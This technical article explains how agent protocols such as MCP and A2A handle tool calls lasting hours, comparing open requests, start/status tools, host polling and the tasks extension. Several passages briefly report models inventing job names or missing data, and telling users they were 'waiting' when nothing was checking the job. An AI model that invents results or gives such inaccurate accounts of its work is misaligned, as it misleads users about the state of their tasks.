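# Long-running and asynchronous tool operations in agent protocols

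## What goes wrong when a tool call takes hours

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a job in many steps and chooses each step itself. On its own, the model only produces text, so it needs tool calls to look something up, change a file or send an email. In a tool call, the model writes the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with, and the software around the model runs the tool and returns the result.

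Agent protocols are shared rules that let an agent from one company use a tool from another. Two open standards are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which AI applications call tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), through which one agent gives work to another. In *A2A v1.0*, the developer Ghumare (2026) traces the difference between MCP and A2A to how much the caller can see: an A2A client gets a description of the other agent, an ID for the piece of work and the states the work passes through, but never that agent's tools, memory or plan.

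Most tool calls finish so quickly that the wait goes unnoticed, but when one takes hours, nearly every part of the ordinary request-response exchange becomes a problem.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) splits the work among three kinds of program. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat app or a code editor. It runs the model, asks the user for consent and keeps the full conversation. Inside the host are one or more clients, each connected to exactly one server. The server offers tools and carries out the calls, either on the user's machine or remotely. It receives only the information it needs, so if the user types "wait, stop" into the chat, the running job is unaffected until the client sends the server a message about it.

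Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a plain text format for asking another program to run a function. A request carries an ID, a method name ("tools/call" for a tool) and the arguments. The server answers with one response, which has the same ID and contains either a result or an error. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) describes the client as blocking by default, meaning that it waits until the response arrives. In the meantime, the server may send progress notifications if the client asked for them. These report how far the work has got, but the result arrives only in the response.

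### How the messages travel

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two standard transports, or ways of carrying messages. In one of them, stdio (standard input and output), the client starts the server as a subprocess on the same machine, and the two exchange lines of text over one shared channel. If the server crashes, the requests it was working on are lost. Under MCP's rules for stdio, the client should then start a new server process, and it can resend the requests.

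Remote servers need the other transport, which the official Model Context Protocol specification describes on its page *Streamable HTTP*. The client sends each request as its own HTTP POST, the kind of web request a browser makes when someone submits a form. The server replies with either a single JSON object or a stream of Server-Sent Events (SSE), a web response that stays open so that the server can send several messages. On the stream, the server sends any progress notifications first, then the final response, after which the stream closes.

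A long-lived stream is easily disrupted. Traffic between client and server usually passes through proxies and load balancers, which may close an idle connection or buffer messages and deliver them late. The maintainers suggest that servers occasionally send a comment line, which carries no data, to keep the connection from going idle, and add a header requesting that proxies not buffer messages. Neither measure helps when the user's machine goes to sleep.

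### Forty repositories

Suppose a company needs to move 40 code repositories to a new version of a library, and a user asks an agent to do it. (A repository holds one program's source code and its history.) The agent makes one tool call to a remote server, which updates the repositories one after another. Each takes 4.5 minutes, so the call takes three hours.

At minute 40 the user closes the laptop, which drops the client's connection. Eight repositories are done and the ninth is half a minute from finishing. At minute 100 the user returns, notices a mistake in the instructions and wants to stop the work. If the server has kept working, 22 repositories contain the mistake, the server is a minute into the 23rd, and 17 are untouched.

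A tool call that takes hours, sent as an ordinary request that waits for its response, will probably time out before the user closes the laptop. The Model Context Protocol's rules on cancellation advise a time limit on every request, after which the client should cancel the request and stop waiting. A client may restart the clock whenever a progress notification arrives, but it should still enforce an overall maximum so that a broken server can't tie it up forever. This advice is sensible, but the limits are short in practice. *ACP MCP client should reset JSON-RPC tool-call timeout on notifications/progress*, a forum report by a user of the code editor Cursor, describes a server that sent progress every 20 to 30 seconds while it waited for a person to act. Cursor ended the call at about 60 seconds anyway, and time spent on the approval prompt seemed to count toward the same limit. Cursor's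 staff confirmed the fault, traced it to a setting that their client did not pass on, and had no date for a fix.

Cursor's 60-second limit would kill the migration before the first repository was finished. A client that restarted its clock on progress would also time out if the server reported only once per repository, every four and a half minutes. According to *Tasks*, the official Model Context Protocol guide, timeouts in clients and intermediaries make blocking impractical beyond a few seconds. That is less than Cursor allows, but both limits are far too short for a three-hour job. A2A's basic call for sending work also blocks by default, and Ghumare thinks this is the most likely cause when developers complain that their agent calls time out.

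Suppose the timeouts are generous and the call survives to minute 40. Now the connection drops. Older versions of Streamable HTTP had a mechanism by which a client could reconnect and collect the messages it had missed. The maintainers took it out in July 2026. Since then, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog, a broken stream loses the request, and the client must issue it again as a new request with a new ID. (The server must also treat the closed stream as a cancellation, which is a contentious rule.)

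Even if the server ignores the disconnect and finishes all 40 repositories, at minute 180 it has nowhere to send the result. This was a central complaint in *SEP-1686* (Bansal and Chang, 2025), the proposal that first brought tasks into MCP. (A SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is a numbered document that proposes a change to the protocol and argues for it.) At the time, a client had no way to request a result a second time, so if the response was lost, the only remedy was to call the tool again and wait another three hours.

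Repeating a call is wasteful if the tool only searches, and may do harm if the tool changes something. The second migration call starts at repository 1. Unless the developer built in a check for earlier work, the tool will rewrite the same code again or file a second set of changes for review. The new request has a new ID, so nothing in the protocol marks it as a repeat. Code is at least easy to restore. *MCP Tasks (async)* (Davis, 2026), a talk by a technologist at the workflow software company Temporal, describes a purchase-order system whose long-running tool pays invoices. A careless retry there could pay a supplier twice.

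A client may also be unable to tell whether a server is still working or crashed an hour ago, because progress notifications are optional. Bansal and Chang pointed out that the client had no way to ask, even though the server might have dropped the call. A user who has heard nothing by minute 30 can give up and possibly lose six finished repositories, or wait and possibly spend another two and a half hours on a job that has already failed.

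All of these problems get worse the longer a call runs, because there is more time for something to interrupt it. Davis's examples include a dropped network, a crashed agent, a stopped server and an approver who has gone on vacation.

### Three cases from Amazon

The migration is invented, but it resembles one of the six use cases that Bansal and Chang give in support of their proposal, all of which Amazon had met in its own teams or among its customers. Amazon's code migration tools analyse a program's dependencies, replace outdated features and check the result across several repositories, which takes minutes to hours. To fit this into MCP, developers had split each operation into two tools, one that created a job and one that fetched it, and relied on the model to keep track of the job and keep checking it. One team found that the model made up job names if it had not listed the real ones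 first.

In another case, customers in healthcare and life sciences wanted to put their software for predicting drug interactions behind MCP. One job sends hundreds of thousands of data points through several prediction models and can take several hours, so starting over can waste hours of computation. These customers had found no workaround. Bansal and Chang expected them to stay with their existing platforms if MCP could not handle long calls.

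Amazon's internal test system runs thousands of cases. A single tool call covering a full run would take hours, and either the client or the server would time out. Even without a timeout, a call that returns one response at the end would prevent the agent from starting on the first failure while the remaining tests run, which a developer would like it to do.

These cases all come from one company and appear in a proposal that depended on them for support. The customers' names are removed, and there is no count of how many calls failed. The cases show that serious users had long calls, but not how common those calls are. Even if they are rare, a job that takes several hours can't finish within a one-minute limit.

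### From the first version to the tasks extension

MCP versions are named by date. The first is 2024-11-05, from the month Anthropic launched the protocol. Version 2025-03-26 introduced Streamable HTTP, which replaced an earlier transport for remote servers. Bansal and Chang filed their proposal in October 2025, and version 2025-11-25 included tasks as an experimental part of the core protocol. A task is the server's record of a piece of work, and it persists after the request that started the work has ended. According to Techzine's *Model Context Protocol receives major update on its first anniversary*, Anthropic wanted to try the design in real use before settling it.

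Davis said in 2026, before the redesign came out, that hardly any agents supported tasks because client builders had good reason to wait. The exchange was complicated and about to change. The 2026-07-28 version of MCP changed it and made the protocol stateless, which means that every request carries all the protocol information needed to handle it, and any copy of a server can answer without a shared record of the session. Tasks moved from the core to an extension, an optional addition that a client and a server must both support. The Model Context Protocol maintainers explained that production use had revealed enough to redesign that tasks fit better as an extension. Anyone who had built on the November design had to migrate. The move may be temporary, since SEP-2663, the proposal behind it, foresees a return to the core once the extension is stable and widely adopted.

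Google launched A2A, the younger protocol, in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. According to Ghumare, version 1.0 froze on 12 March 2026 and changed so much that almost every guide from 2025, including his own, became wrong in its details. On 17 August 2026 the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation.

Support for long-running work in everyday products is even more recent. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced on 24 November 2026 that tasks were generally available in Claude, thirteen months after the original proposal. The specification should change more predictably from now on, because *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) commits the maintainers to two releases a year.

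### Four approaches

Developers have four main ways of handling a call that takes hours:

1. Keep the original request open until the work is done, with progress notifications along the way.
2. Offer ordinary tools, one that starts the job and returns an identifier and others that check on it or fetch the result, and let the model call them.
3. Have the server return a task, whose status the host application then polls (asks for repeatedly) without involving the model.
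4. Have the server push updates to the client, either over an open stream or to a webhook, a web address that the client's side has registered for the purpose.

A system can combine these methods. MCP's tasks extension uses polling by default, but a server may also push status updates to clients that request them. An A2A client can follow the same task by polling, streaming or webhook. For the 40 repositories, a server might stream progress while the laptop is open and keep a task that the host can poll when the user comes back at minute 100.

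## The case for keeping the request open

The simplest way to handle a tool call that takes hours is to treat it like any other, with one request and one response. The programmer writes something that resembles a function call. The client doesn't have to poll for the job's status or store its ID, and the server can discard the call's state as soon as it has responded.

Keeping the request open saves a lot of work because the server can hand the result straight to the waiting client without keeping a record of the job. Bansal and Chang, who wanted servers to keep records of long jobs, acknowledged the extra work this creates. The server should limit the number of jobs per client and the time it holds their results, clear out expired ones, and check who is asking, because a stranger who guesses a job's ID might otherwise read the result.

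A server that stores little about its clients is also easier to run. A busy remote server is many copies of one program behind a load balancer, which passes each request to one of the copies. Under older versions of MCP, client and server began with a handshake, and the copy that handled it stored the client's session. In *Make MCP Stateless*, the proposal that abolished the handshake, Hefner and Roth (2025) objected that operators had to route each client back to the same copy, and that a client had to start over if its copy failed. Now that the protocol is stateless, a remote server that used to need a shared store of sessions can run behind a plain load balancer that sends requests to each copy in turn, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

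A three-hour request fits the stateless design only at the start, when any copy of the server can accept it. That copy is then tied to one client until the work ends, and if it fails at minute 170, nearly three hours of work may be lost. Hefner and Roth concede that streams are not fully stateless, but argue that each stream belongs to a single web request and that nobody has to use one.

### Progress on the request's own stream

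Keeping the request open doesn't have to leave the user in the dark. Suppose the client calls the migration tool for the 40 repositories and wants updates. It adds a progress token, a label of its own choosing, to the request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "migrate_repositories",
    "arguments": { "library": "example-lib", "version": "3.0" },
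    "_meta": { "progressToken": "migration-1" }
  }
}
```

(A full request also states the protocol version and the client's optional features.) The token can be a string or an integer, but no two active requests may share one. After 36 minutes the server has finished eight repositories and starts on the ninth. It sends a progress notification:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/progress",
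  "params": {
    "progressToken": "migration-1",
    "progress": 8,
    "total": 40,
    "message": "Updating repository 9 of 40"
  }
}
```

The token ties the update to the call. The total is optional, but without it the client can't show a percentage. The message is optional too, and should be something a person can read. A notification has no ID and gets no reply, so the server never learns whether anyone saw it. When all 40 repositories are done, the server sends the response:

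```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Updated 40 of 40 repositories" }
    ]
  }
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Progress* (2026) requires the progress value to rise with every notification, even if the server doesn't know the total. A server still working on repository 9 therefore can't send 8 again to show that it is still running. It can send 8.2, since fractions are allowed, but then it needs a way to measure progress within a repository. The count also can't go down if repository 6 needs to be redone.

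In the 2026-07-28 version of the Model Context Protocol specification, progress notifications travel only on the response stream of the request they describe, not on the separate long-lived stream for other notifications, such as changes to the list of tools. If the server answers with a single JSON object instead of a stream, it cannot send progress notifications. Under the protocol's November 2025 progress rules, a progress token stayed valid for the whole life of a task, but tasks in the new extension have no progress notifications.

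In the migration, the server would report the ninth repository finished at minute 40.5. The user closed the laptop at minute 40.

### Two clocks

The timeout rules in Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* effectively give each call two timers, one that the client may restart when the call makes progress and one that covers the whole call and never restarts.

With sensible settings, the two limits work well together. A client might allow ten minutes between updates and four hours in total. The migration sends an update every 4.5 minutes, so a healthy server stays well within the first limit. If the server hangs just after its update at minute 36, the client stops waiting at minute 46 instead of at the four-hour limit. If a faulty server keeps sending meaningless updates, the four-hour limit ends the call.

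The maintainers set no default length for either clock. They ask only that SDKs (software development kits, the libraries developers use to build clients and servers) let developers choose a timeout for each request. The limits therefore depend on the client, as does whether progress restarts the clock. Slides by the developer evalstate for a 2025 summit listed among MCP's practical problems that some clients restarted their clocks on progress and others didn't. Cursor's one-minute cutoff, which ignored progress, was an example.

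Server developers can do little about this. The metadata that Hefner and Roth specified for each request covers the protocol version, the client's name, its optional features and how detailed the logs should be, but not how long the client will wait. A server can send updates every few seconds in case the client resets its timeout when it receives them, but if the client doesn't, the server can't detect that until the call fails.

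The time a user takes to answer a question no longer has to count toward the request's timeout. Since July 2026, a server that needs something from the user ends the request with a result containing the question, and the client resends the original request with the answer attached, so no connection has to stay open in the meantime.

### Picking up a broken stream

Better settings can fix a timeout, but not a connection lost because a laptop went to sleep. In 2025 several developers proposed handling lost connections in the transport itself. Bansal and Chang name three proposals, #1335, #1442 and #1597, which together covered dropped connections, retries and stream management. None of the three is on the Model Context Protocol's list of proposals, but many of their ideas survived in other proposals. SEP-1699 replaced part of #1335. mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* dates #1442 to September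 2025 and lists five authors, including Jonathan Hefner and Mark Roth, whose SEP-2575 later removed the handshake, the main change #1442 had called for.

Streamable HTTP already had a way to resume a stream, and Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) describes the last version of that mechanism. The server could attach an ID to each event it sent. A client that lost the connection put the last ID it had received in the Last-Event-ID header of a new web request. The server could then replay what it would have sent on that stream since that event, and continue from there. Losing the connection did not count as cancelling the call.

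This would have worked well for the migration. Suppose the update at minute 36 had the ID "m-8". When the user opens the laptop at minute 100, the client asks for everything after m-8. The server replays 14 updates, for repositories 9 to 22, and the stream continues with the 23rd. But servers didn't have to support any of this, so a client couldn't count on it.

Holding a connection open for three hours was still a problem, because the rules discouraged servers from closing a stream before they had sent the response. *Support SSE polling via server-side disconnect* (Hefner, 2025) proposed letting servers disconnect early, and the November 2025 version adopted the idea. The server first sends an empty event with an ID, which the client can use to resume the stream. The server may then disconnect at any time, preferably after telling the client how many milliseconds to wait before reconnecting.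 With a wait of five minutes, the migration needs about 36 brief connections instead of one long one.

This was probably the best version of the open request that MCP has had. The programmer still saw one request and one response, although no connection existed for most of the three hours. But the server had to store every message the client had not yet collected, and whichever copy of the server the client reconnected to had to be able to find them. A server that does this is already keeping a record of the job, with an event ID in place of a task ID.

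The July 2026 version removed event IDs, replay and early hang-ups together. Hefner and Roth gave two reasons. Under their proposal a closed stream cancels the request, which leaves nothing to resume, and resumption forces servers to hold state for each request across connection failures, which a stateless protocol is supposed to avoid. The first reason follows from another choice in the same proposal, so the argument depends mostly on the second. Resumption also had no counterpart on stdio. Bansal and Chang had complained that such fixes would leave developers solving the same problem differently on each transport, and Hefner and Roth hold that a feature that works on only one transport in effect creates two protocols.

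Hefner and Roth are the developers who did most to make requests self-contained, but even they require tasks for work that has to survive a lost connection. They therefore don't recommend keeping a request open for a three-hour job.

The removal of resumption had critics. In *MCP 2026-07-28*, the software company noze counts resumption among the new version's losses and expects people on mobile networks to have to repeat work as a result. Nango, which sells integration software, warns that a client may be unable to determine whether a tool made its changes before the stream dropped, and advises automatic retries only for tools that are safe to run twice.

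The amount of repeated work depends heavily on the length of the call. Suppose connections drop at random, *r* times an hour on average, and every drop means starting again. A job that needs *T* hours without interruption will then take (e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r* hours on average, not counting any delay before each retry. With one drop every two hours (*r* = 0.5), a one-minute call still takes about a minute on average, and a half-hour call takes 34 minutes. The three-hour migration takes seven hours on average and has only a 22% chance of finishing on the first attempt. This fits the MCP course from the consultancy Bitovi, which recommends progress notifications for work measured in seconds.

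Shorter calls could also make the open request workable. If the tool updates one repository at a time, the client makes 40 calls of 4.5 minutes each. At the same rate of drops, the whole migration averages three hours and three minutes, because each drop loses the work on at most one repository. The client keeps the list of finished repositories, so the server still doesn't need to store anything between calls. When the user closes the laptop at minute 40, the work stops at the ninth repository, so the mistake in the instructions affects at most nine repositories instead of 22.

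Splitting a job into shorter calls has its own drawbacks. The client's time limit must allow at least 4.5 minutes per call, which Cursor's did not. If the model makes each call itself, it has to get the next step right 40 times. The job makes no progress while the laptop is asleep, so work left overnight may not be finished by morning. Some jobs can't be divided, or can be divided only inside the server, where the client can't see the pieces.

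### When the stream goes quiet

Suppose the connection stays open, but it is now minute 60 and the last update came at minute 36. Bansal and Chang argued that no improvement to the transport can show whether the job is still running, because checking the connection shows only that the connection works.

Hefner and Roth addressed a similar question when they removed ping, a message that either side could send to check whether the other was still there. They argued that any normal call already proves the server is alive, and that keep-alive signals and the status of the server's process cover the remaining cases. The argument is good for servers, but these checks can miss a job that has died or stalled. The load balancer may send the normal call to a different copy of the server, and a web framework can keep sending keep-alive lines while the migration code behind it is stuck.

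A better reply is that servers should report progress on a schedule. If a tool's developer promises an update at least once a minute, three minutes of silence is good evidence that something is wrong, which the client can act on using its first clock. The rule that progress values must rise helps, because the code has to do some work, or at least count something, before it can send an accurate higher value. A stored record is not obviously better evidence, because if the program doing the work crashes and nothing corrects the record, a client that asks will keep being told that the job is in progress. Either way, a developer has to write code that detects when work has stopped. An open stream has a small advantage, since a server crash will usually break it.

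But no rule requires a server to send updates on a schedule, or at all, so a client connecting to a server for the first time can't know what silence means. The maintainers could fix that by requiring updates at a set interval. That wouldn't resolve Bansal and Chang's other complaint, that a client should be able to come back for a result later, and more than once if necessary. With resumption gone, an open request gives the user who returns at minute 100 no way to do that.

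## The case for using ordinary tools to start and check a job

A server can let the user come back later for a result without any new protocol feature. For example, it can replace a migration tool that takes three hours with three tools that each take about a second. `start_migration` starts the job and returns its ID. `get_migration_status` takes the ID and returns the job's progress. `get_migration_result` takes the ID and returns the final report once it is ready. The model controls when each tool is called.

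For the 40 repositories, the model calls `start_migration` and the server answers at once:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Started migration mig_x4k9q2" }
    ],
    "structuredContent": { "job_id": "mig_x4k9q2" }
  }
}
```

As far as the protocol is concerned, this call is complete, although the server has barely opened the first repository. The ID is now part of the conversation, and the model copies it into later calls:

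```json
{
  "name": "get_migration_status",
  "arguments": { "job_id": "mig_x4k9q2" }
}
```

When the user closes the laptop at minute 40, the only request that could be open is a status check, which is safe to repeat. The server keeps running the job. At minute 100 the user reopens the conversation and mentions the mistake. The model checks the status and, if the server also has a tool for stopping jobs, can stop this one before it changes more repositories.

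If the connection drops before the job ID arrives, the model can't refer to the migration the server is running, and calling `start_migration` again would launch another one. But this risk exists only at the start, for about a second instead of three hours, and a fourth tool that lists current jobs would let the model find the lost one.

### What the pattern has going for it

The pattern works with every client that can call tools, whereas the Model Context Protocol tasks extension needs a client that supports it. A developer who ships three ordinary tools doesn't have to wait for client builders to add support. Each call also finishes well within even Cursor's 60-second limit.

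The pattern also lets the model decide what to do next. Suppose at minute 15 the status shows three finished repositories, all failing the same test. A program that polls until the job is complete would keep going for another 165 minutes. A model can read the error, infer that the other 37 will probably fail the same way, and ask the user what to do.

### Handles in the 2026 version of MCP

The July 2026 version of MCP recommends part of this pattern. Previously, servers could attach their state to a session, which the client identified with a header on each request. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed removing sessions because server developers couldn't tell how long one would last. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one from launch until exit. Almost no client resumed a session after a disconnect. The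 model could therefore lose access to a job that belonged to a session by its next call.

The maintainers accepted the proposal, SEP-2567. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, servers that need state across calls should now use explicit handles. A handle is a string that the server creates, returns from one tool and accepts as an argument in others, like the job ID above. The protocol has no special type for handles. A Model Context Protocol draft requires an identifier for any state that spans several requests, and gives long-running tasks as an example.

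Handles were already common. Alexander points to the official GitHub server, where one tool creates a pull request and returns its number, and other tools take that number to update or merge the pull request. He also had a language model classify a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers. By the model's classification, 90% never referred to the session ID, and only 2.5% used it to store application state.

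Because a handle appears in the conversation, any client that saves its chats saves the handle too. The user could start the migration on a laptop and ask about it from a phone. An agent can also give part of the work to a second agent, called a subagent, and pass it the handle.

Alexander advises server developers to make handles opaque, because a model may try to guess one that follows a visible pattern. Alexander also recommends stating in the tool's description how long the job's record lasts, since the model won't see a policy that exists only in the server's documentation. If the record has expired, the error should make that clear, or the model may keep retrying. Handles also end up in chat logs, which is another reason for a server to check who is making the request.

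SEP-2567 supports the three-tool pattern less than it first appears to. Its main example is a shopping basket, which changes only when the model adds something to it, whereas a migration changes by itself, so something has to keep checking it. The handle lets the model refer to the job, but the proposal doesn't settle whether the model should do the checking.

### What went wrong at Amazon

Bansal and Chang argue against having a model poll. They write that it's expensive, and that it's unreliable because a developer can only write instructions and hope the model follows them. They describe three failures.

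In the first failure, one team's model invented job names unless it had listed the real ones. In the second, a research tool took a long time to write a report, and the model would check the status once and then end its turn, telling the user that it was "waiting". Nothing more happened until the user sent another message. The server's developers also couldn't predict when anyone would collect the report, so they didn't know how long to keep it. The third failure came from fixing the second with a wait tool, which keeps the model's turn going but prevents the model from doing anything else until the tool returns.

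Bansal and Chang report these failures but don't count them, name the models or show the instructions that the models had. The reports date from October 2025, several generations of models ago.

The premature "waiting" message comes from how the host runs the agent and doesn't depend much on the model. The host calls the model in a loop, again after each tool result. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys agent frameworks and lists several that end the loop when the model's output contains no tool call, including OpenAI's Agents framework and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. In these frameworks, replying only "I'll check again in five minutes" ends the run, and the model has no timer of its own to restart it. Some other frameworks, such as Hugging Face's smolagents, have the model call a dedicated tool to finish, which should prevent some of these accidental endings.

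Another problem with a wait tool on a remote server is that waiting is itself a long tool call. If the client ends every call after 60 seconds, a three-hour wait takes at least 180 calls.

### Are newer models better at this?

The complaint about invented IDs is probably the most dated. Alexander argues that current models reliably carry file paths, commit hashes and similar identifiers through a conversation, though he gives no measurements. *Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao et al., 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It describes software that answers each tool call immediately with a placeholder ID, runs the tool in the background and adds the real result to the conversation later. In the meantime, the model can use the placeholder as an argument in other calls. On 300 software repair tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 79.3% with this software and 79.0% without it, and was 1.4 times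 as fast with it. If the model had often garbled the placeholders, its success rate should have dropped.

Older and smaller models had more trouble. In *AsyncTool*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models two or three unrelated tasks at once and delayed the result of every tool call. A good model would switch to another task while it waited, but weaker ones often carried on with the same task and made up the missing information. GPT-4.1 had the best score, at only 38%, while the newer GPT-5 got 31%. The scoring was strict, since a model got credit only if it completed every task in the set with the right calls and the right final state.

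Even a model that never miscopies a job ID can lose one if the conversation gets too long and the host replaces the older part with a summary that leaves out the ID. Alexander accepts that this is the harder case. A tool that lists jobs helps here too. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) has one that returns every background process with its status and running time.

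Giving up early is still a problem. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *SentinelBench*, built 100 tasks in which an agent watches a simulated website for an event, such as a stock reaching a certain price. One version of the agent had a sleep tool, so the model had to wake up and check the page itself. The other had a tool called `wait_for`, to which the model gave a condition and a time limit. Ordinary code then compared the page with its earlier state once a second, and consulted a model only about new changes. These are the results for GPT-5.4 at its low reasoning setting:

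| | Model checks (sleep) | Tool checks (`wait_for`) |
|---|---|---|
| Success, tasks up to 10 minutes | 68% | 75% |
| Median cost | $1.17 | $0.23 |
| Median reaction time | 42 s | 52 s |
| Success, tasks up to 40 minutes | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time | 39 s | 55 s |

In the 40-minute tasks, most failures with the sleep tool happened because the model stopped watching before the event. In some of the shorter runs, it stopped after reporting that the event hadn't happened yet, which closely resembles the behaviour at Amazon. Twenty of the 100 tasks contained no event, so the right response was to keep watching. In the 10-minute version, GPT-5.4 did so in 19 of the 20 with `wait_for` but only 14 with sleep. The two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen 3.5 9B, had similar success rates with either tool, but their runs cost about twice as much with sleep.

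The third ability is doing useful work while a job runs. In early 2025 this was very hard for models. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o completed 47% of planning tasks done one step at a time, but 11% of those that required it to overlap steps and allow for delays. Maldaner and colleagues cite a similar gap on another benchmark, Gaia2, where GPT-5 scored 42% overall and zero on the tasks that tested timing.

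Recent models do better, but they still solve fewer tasks when results arrive while they are working. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 200 tasks in which a main agent gave parts of the work to subagents. The results arrived either one at a time while the main agent kept working or all together at the end. All nine agents did worse when results arrived one at a time, solving 26.0% of tasks on average, compared with 29.7% when they arrived together. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 42.3% to 38.2%. In one run, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a subagent still held plans that the task required. This ended the run and cancelled the subagent. The software delivered results automatically, so the agents had trouble even though they didn't have to poll.

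None of these experiments tests the strongest models of late 2026, and none uses start, status and result tools on an MCP server. The results suggest that strong models reliably copy an ID but don't reliably wait long enough. The complaint about the wait tool would still apply to better models, because a tool that blocks the loop does so whichever model is running.

### Should the model or the host do the checking?

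Cost is the clearest reason to have the host check. Every time the model checks, it rereads the whole conversation, including its earlier checks. If the conversation starts at *L* tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) and each check adds *a* more, then *n* checks require the model to read *nL* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. If a conversation starts at 50,000 tokens and each check adds 200, checking the three-hour migration every five minutes means reading about 1.9 million tokens, and checking every minute means reading about 12.2 million. If the host does the checking and calls the model once at the end, the model reads roughly 50,000. Providers often charge less for text the model has recently read, which reduces the difference in cost but doesn't eliminate it.

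A model could check less often, especially if the status included an estimate of the time remaining, but in *SentinelBench* the models tended to sleep for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time, or not at all. Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, report an even steeper cost in a small simulation, where naive polling became about 165 times as expensive as waits got longer. They work for Corvic, which sells a system that lets agents stop and wakes them when there is news. The cost of Corvic's system stayed flat, but an ordinary program that watched for the event was cheaper still. This result is more believable because it counts against their own product.

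Ordinary code is also more reliable at checking. A loop set to check the status every minute for three hours will make all 180 checks, and it won't treat "not finished" as a final answer, though it can crash, and so can the host. The advantage disappears when checking requires judgement. In the 10-minute *SentinelBench* tasks where GPT-5.4 had to act during the task, such as by opening messages to look for an attachment, it did better with sleep (60%) than with `wait_for` (50%). Checking a migration's status needs no such exploration, because the server can return the number of finished repositories directly.

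Polling by the host is also better for the user. When the model polls, the user sees progress as a series of tool calls and whatever the model writes about them. If the host asks for approval before each tool call, the user may have to approve every status check. If the model ends its turn, the last thing on the screen is a message that it is waiting, even though nothing is checking the job. A host that polls can update a status line without involving the model.

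So the host should do the routine checking, and the model should decide what to start and how to respond to what the host reports. *Sema Code* (2026) describes a coding agent that divides the work this way. Its engine checks background commands less often the longer they run, while the model has a tracking ID it can use to read the output or stop the command. Given how the agents in *Async-RBench* handled staggered results, a host should probably also hold back routine updates and interrupt the model only for updates that might change what it does.

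With ordinary tools, though, the host has no standard way to take over checking the job. It has no standard way to recognise `get_migration_status` as a status check or `mig_x4k9q2` as a job handle. Another server might call its tool `check_job`, use different words for "finished" and need five tools where this one needs three. Alexander leaves open a future change that would let servers mark which values are handles, but that alone wouldn't specify how to check a job or recognise that it had ended. Until a client supports protocol-level tasks, which standardise both, the three-tool pattern is the best fallback for a job that must outlast its connection. It works best for jobs of a few minutes, where one or two checks are enough, and for longer jobs where the user is happy to come back and ask.

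## The case for a task that the application polls

The tasks extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives hosts a standard way to check on a job, which the three-tool pattern lacks. The server answers a slow tool call with a task, and the host polls the task with a `tasks/get` request, which works the same way on every server that supports the extension. The model makes the original call and reads the final result, but it isn't involved in the polling.

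Tasks began with SEP-1686, which Bansal and Chang proposed in October 2025. *Tasks Extension* (SEP-2663; Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) kept the idea of a stored record but redesigned most of the rules around it.

### Why add a new kind of record?

Many companies already have systems that store the state, logs and results of long jobs. Bansal and Chang mention AWS Step Functions, Google Cloud's Workflows and the pipelines that build and test software. Before MCP had tasks, a developer who wanted to put one of these systems behind it had two poor choices. The server could offer start and status tools, which worked only if the model used them properly. Or it could hold one tool call open and poll the underlying system itself, which meant the company ran a server just to poll another one. With tasks, the server only has to translate the client's status request into the underlying system's own status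 check.

Two more of their Amazon cases involve doing several things at once. Large companies building automation for sales, legal and HR teams wanted to start many processes together and collect the results later, and were considering their own notification system outside MCP. Inside Amazon, one slow agent in a question-answering system held up all the agents waiting for it. If the host polls, the model can work on something else, although the *Async-RBench* results suggest that models don't always use the time well.

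MCP servers could already offer resources, which are files or other data for clients to read, so a tool could have returned a link to a resource containing the job's status. Bansal and Chang rejected this because a client couldn't tell a resource meant for the model to read from one meant for the application to poll. Every server would have invented its own convention, as with the three tools.

They thought polling suited drug-interaction jobs that last a few minutes, but they wanted push notifications for jobs that last hours. They also acknowledged that polling only partly solved Amazon's testing problem, because a task returns its result only at the end. The 2026 extension still has no way to return part of a result early.

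### States and fields

A task is always in one of five states:

- `working`: the server is processing the call.
- `input_required`: the server needs something from the client, such as a decision from the user, before it can go on.
- `completed`: the tool has returned a result.
- `failed`: a JSON-RPC error ended the call.
- `cancelled`: the call ended early because the client cancelled it.

Model Context Protocol version 2025-11-25 limits how a task can change state. A `working` task can move to any other state. An `input_required` task can go back to `working` or move to one of the three final states, `completed`, `failed` or `cancelled`. A task in a final state never changes state again, so a client that sees one can stop polling. That version required every task to start as `working`. The extension has the same five states, and the same three are final. Most of its tasks also start as `working`,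 but a server may create one in another state.

The original proposal also had the states `submitted`, for a job waiting in a queue, and `unknown`, a last resort for when the server couldn't tell what had happened. Without `submitted`, a migration still waiting for a free machine looks the same as one that is halfway through, unless the server explains the difference in a message.

Every task in the Model Context Protocol extension has these fields:

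| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `taskId` | A string the server creates, random enough that nobody can guess it |
| `status` | One of the five states |
| `statusMessage` | Optional text about the current state, which the host may show to the user or the model |
| `createdAt` | When the server created the task |
| `lastUpdatedAt` | When the server last updated it |
| `ttlMs` | How long after creation the server undertakes to keep the record, in milliseconds, or `null` for no limit |
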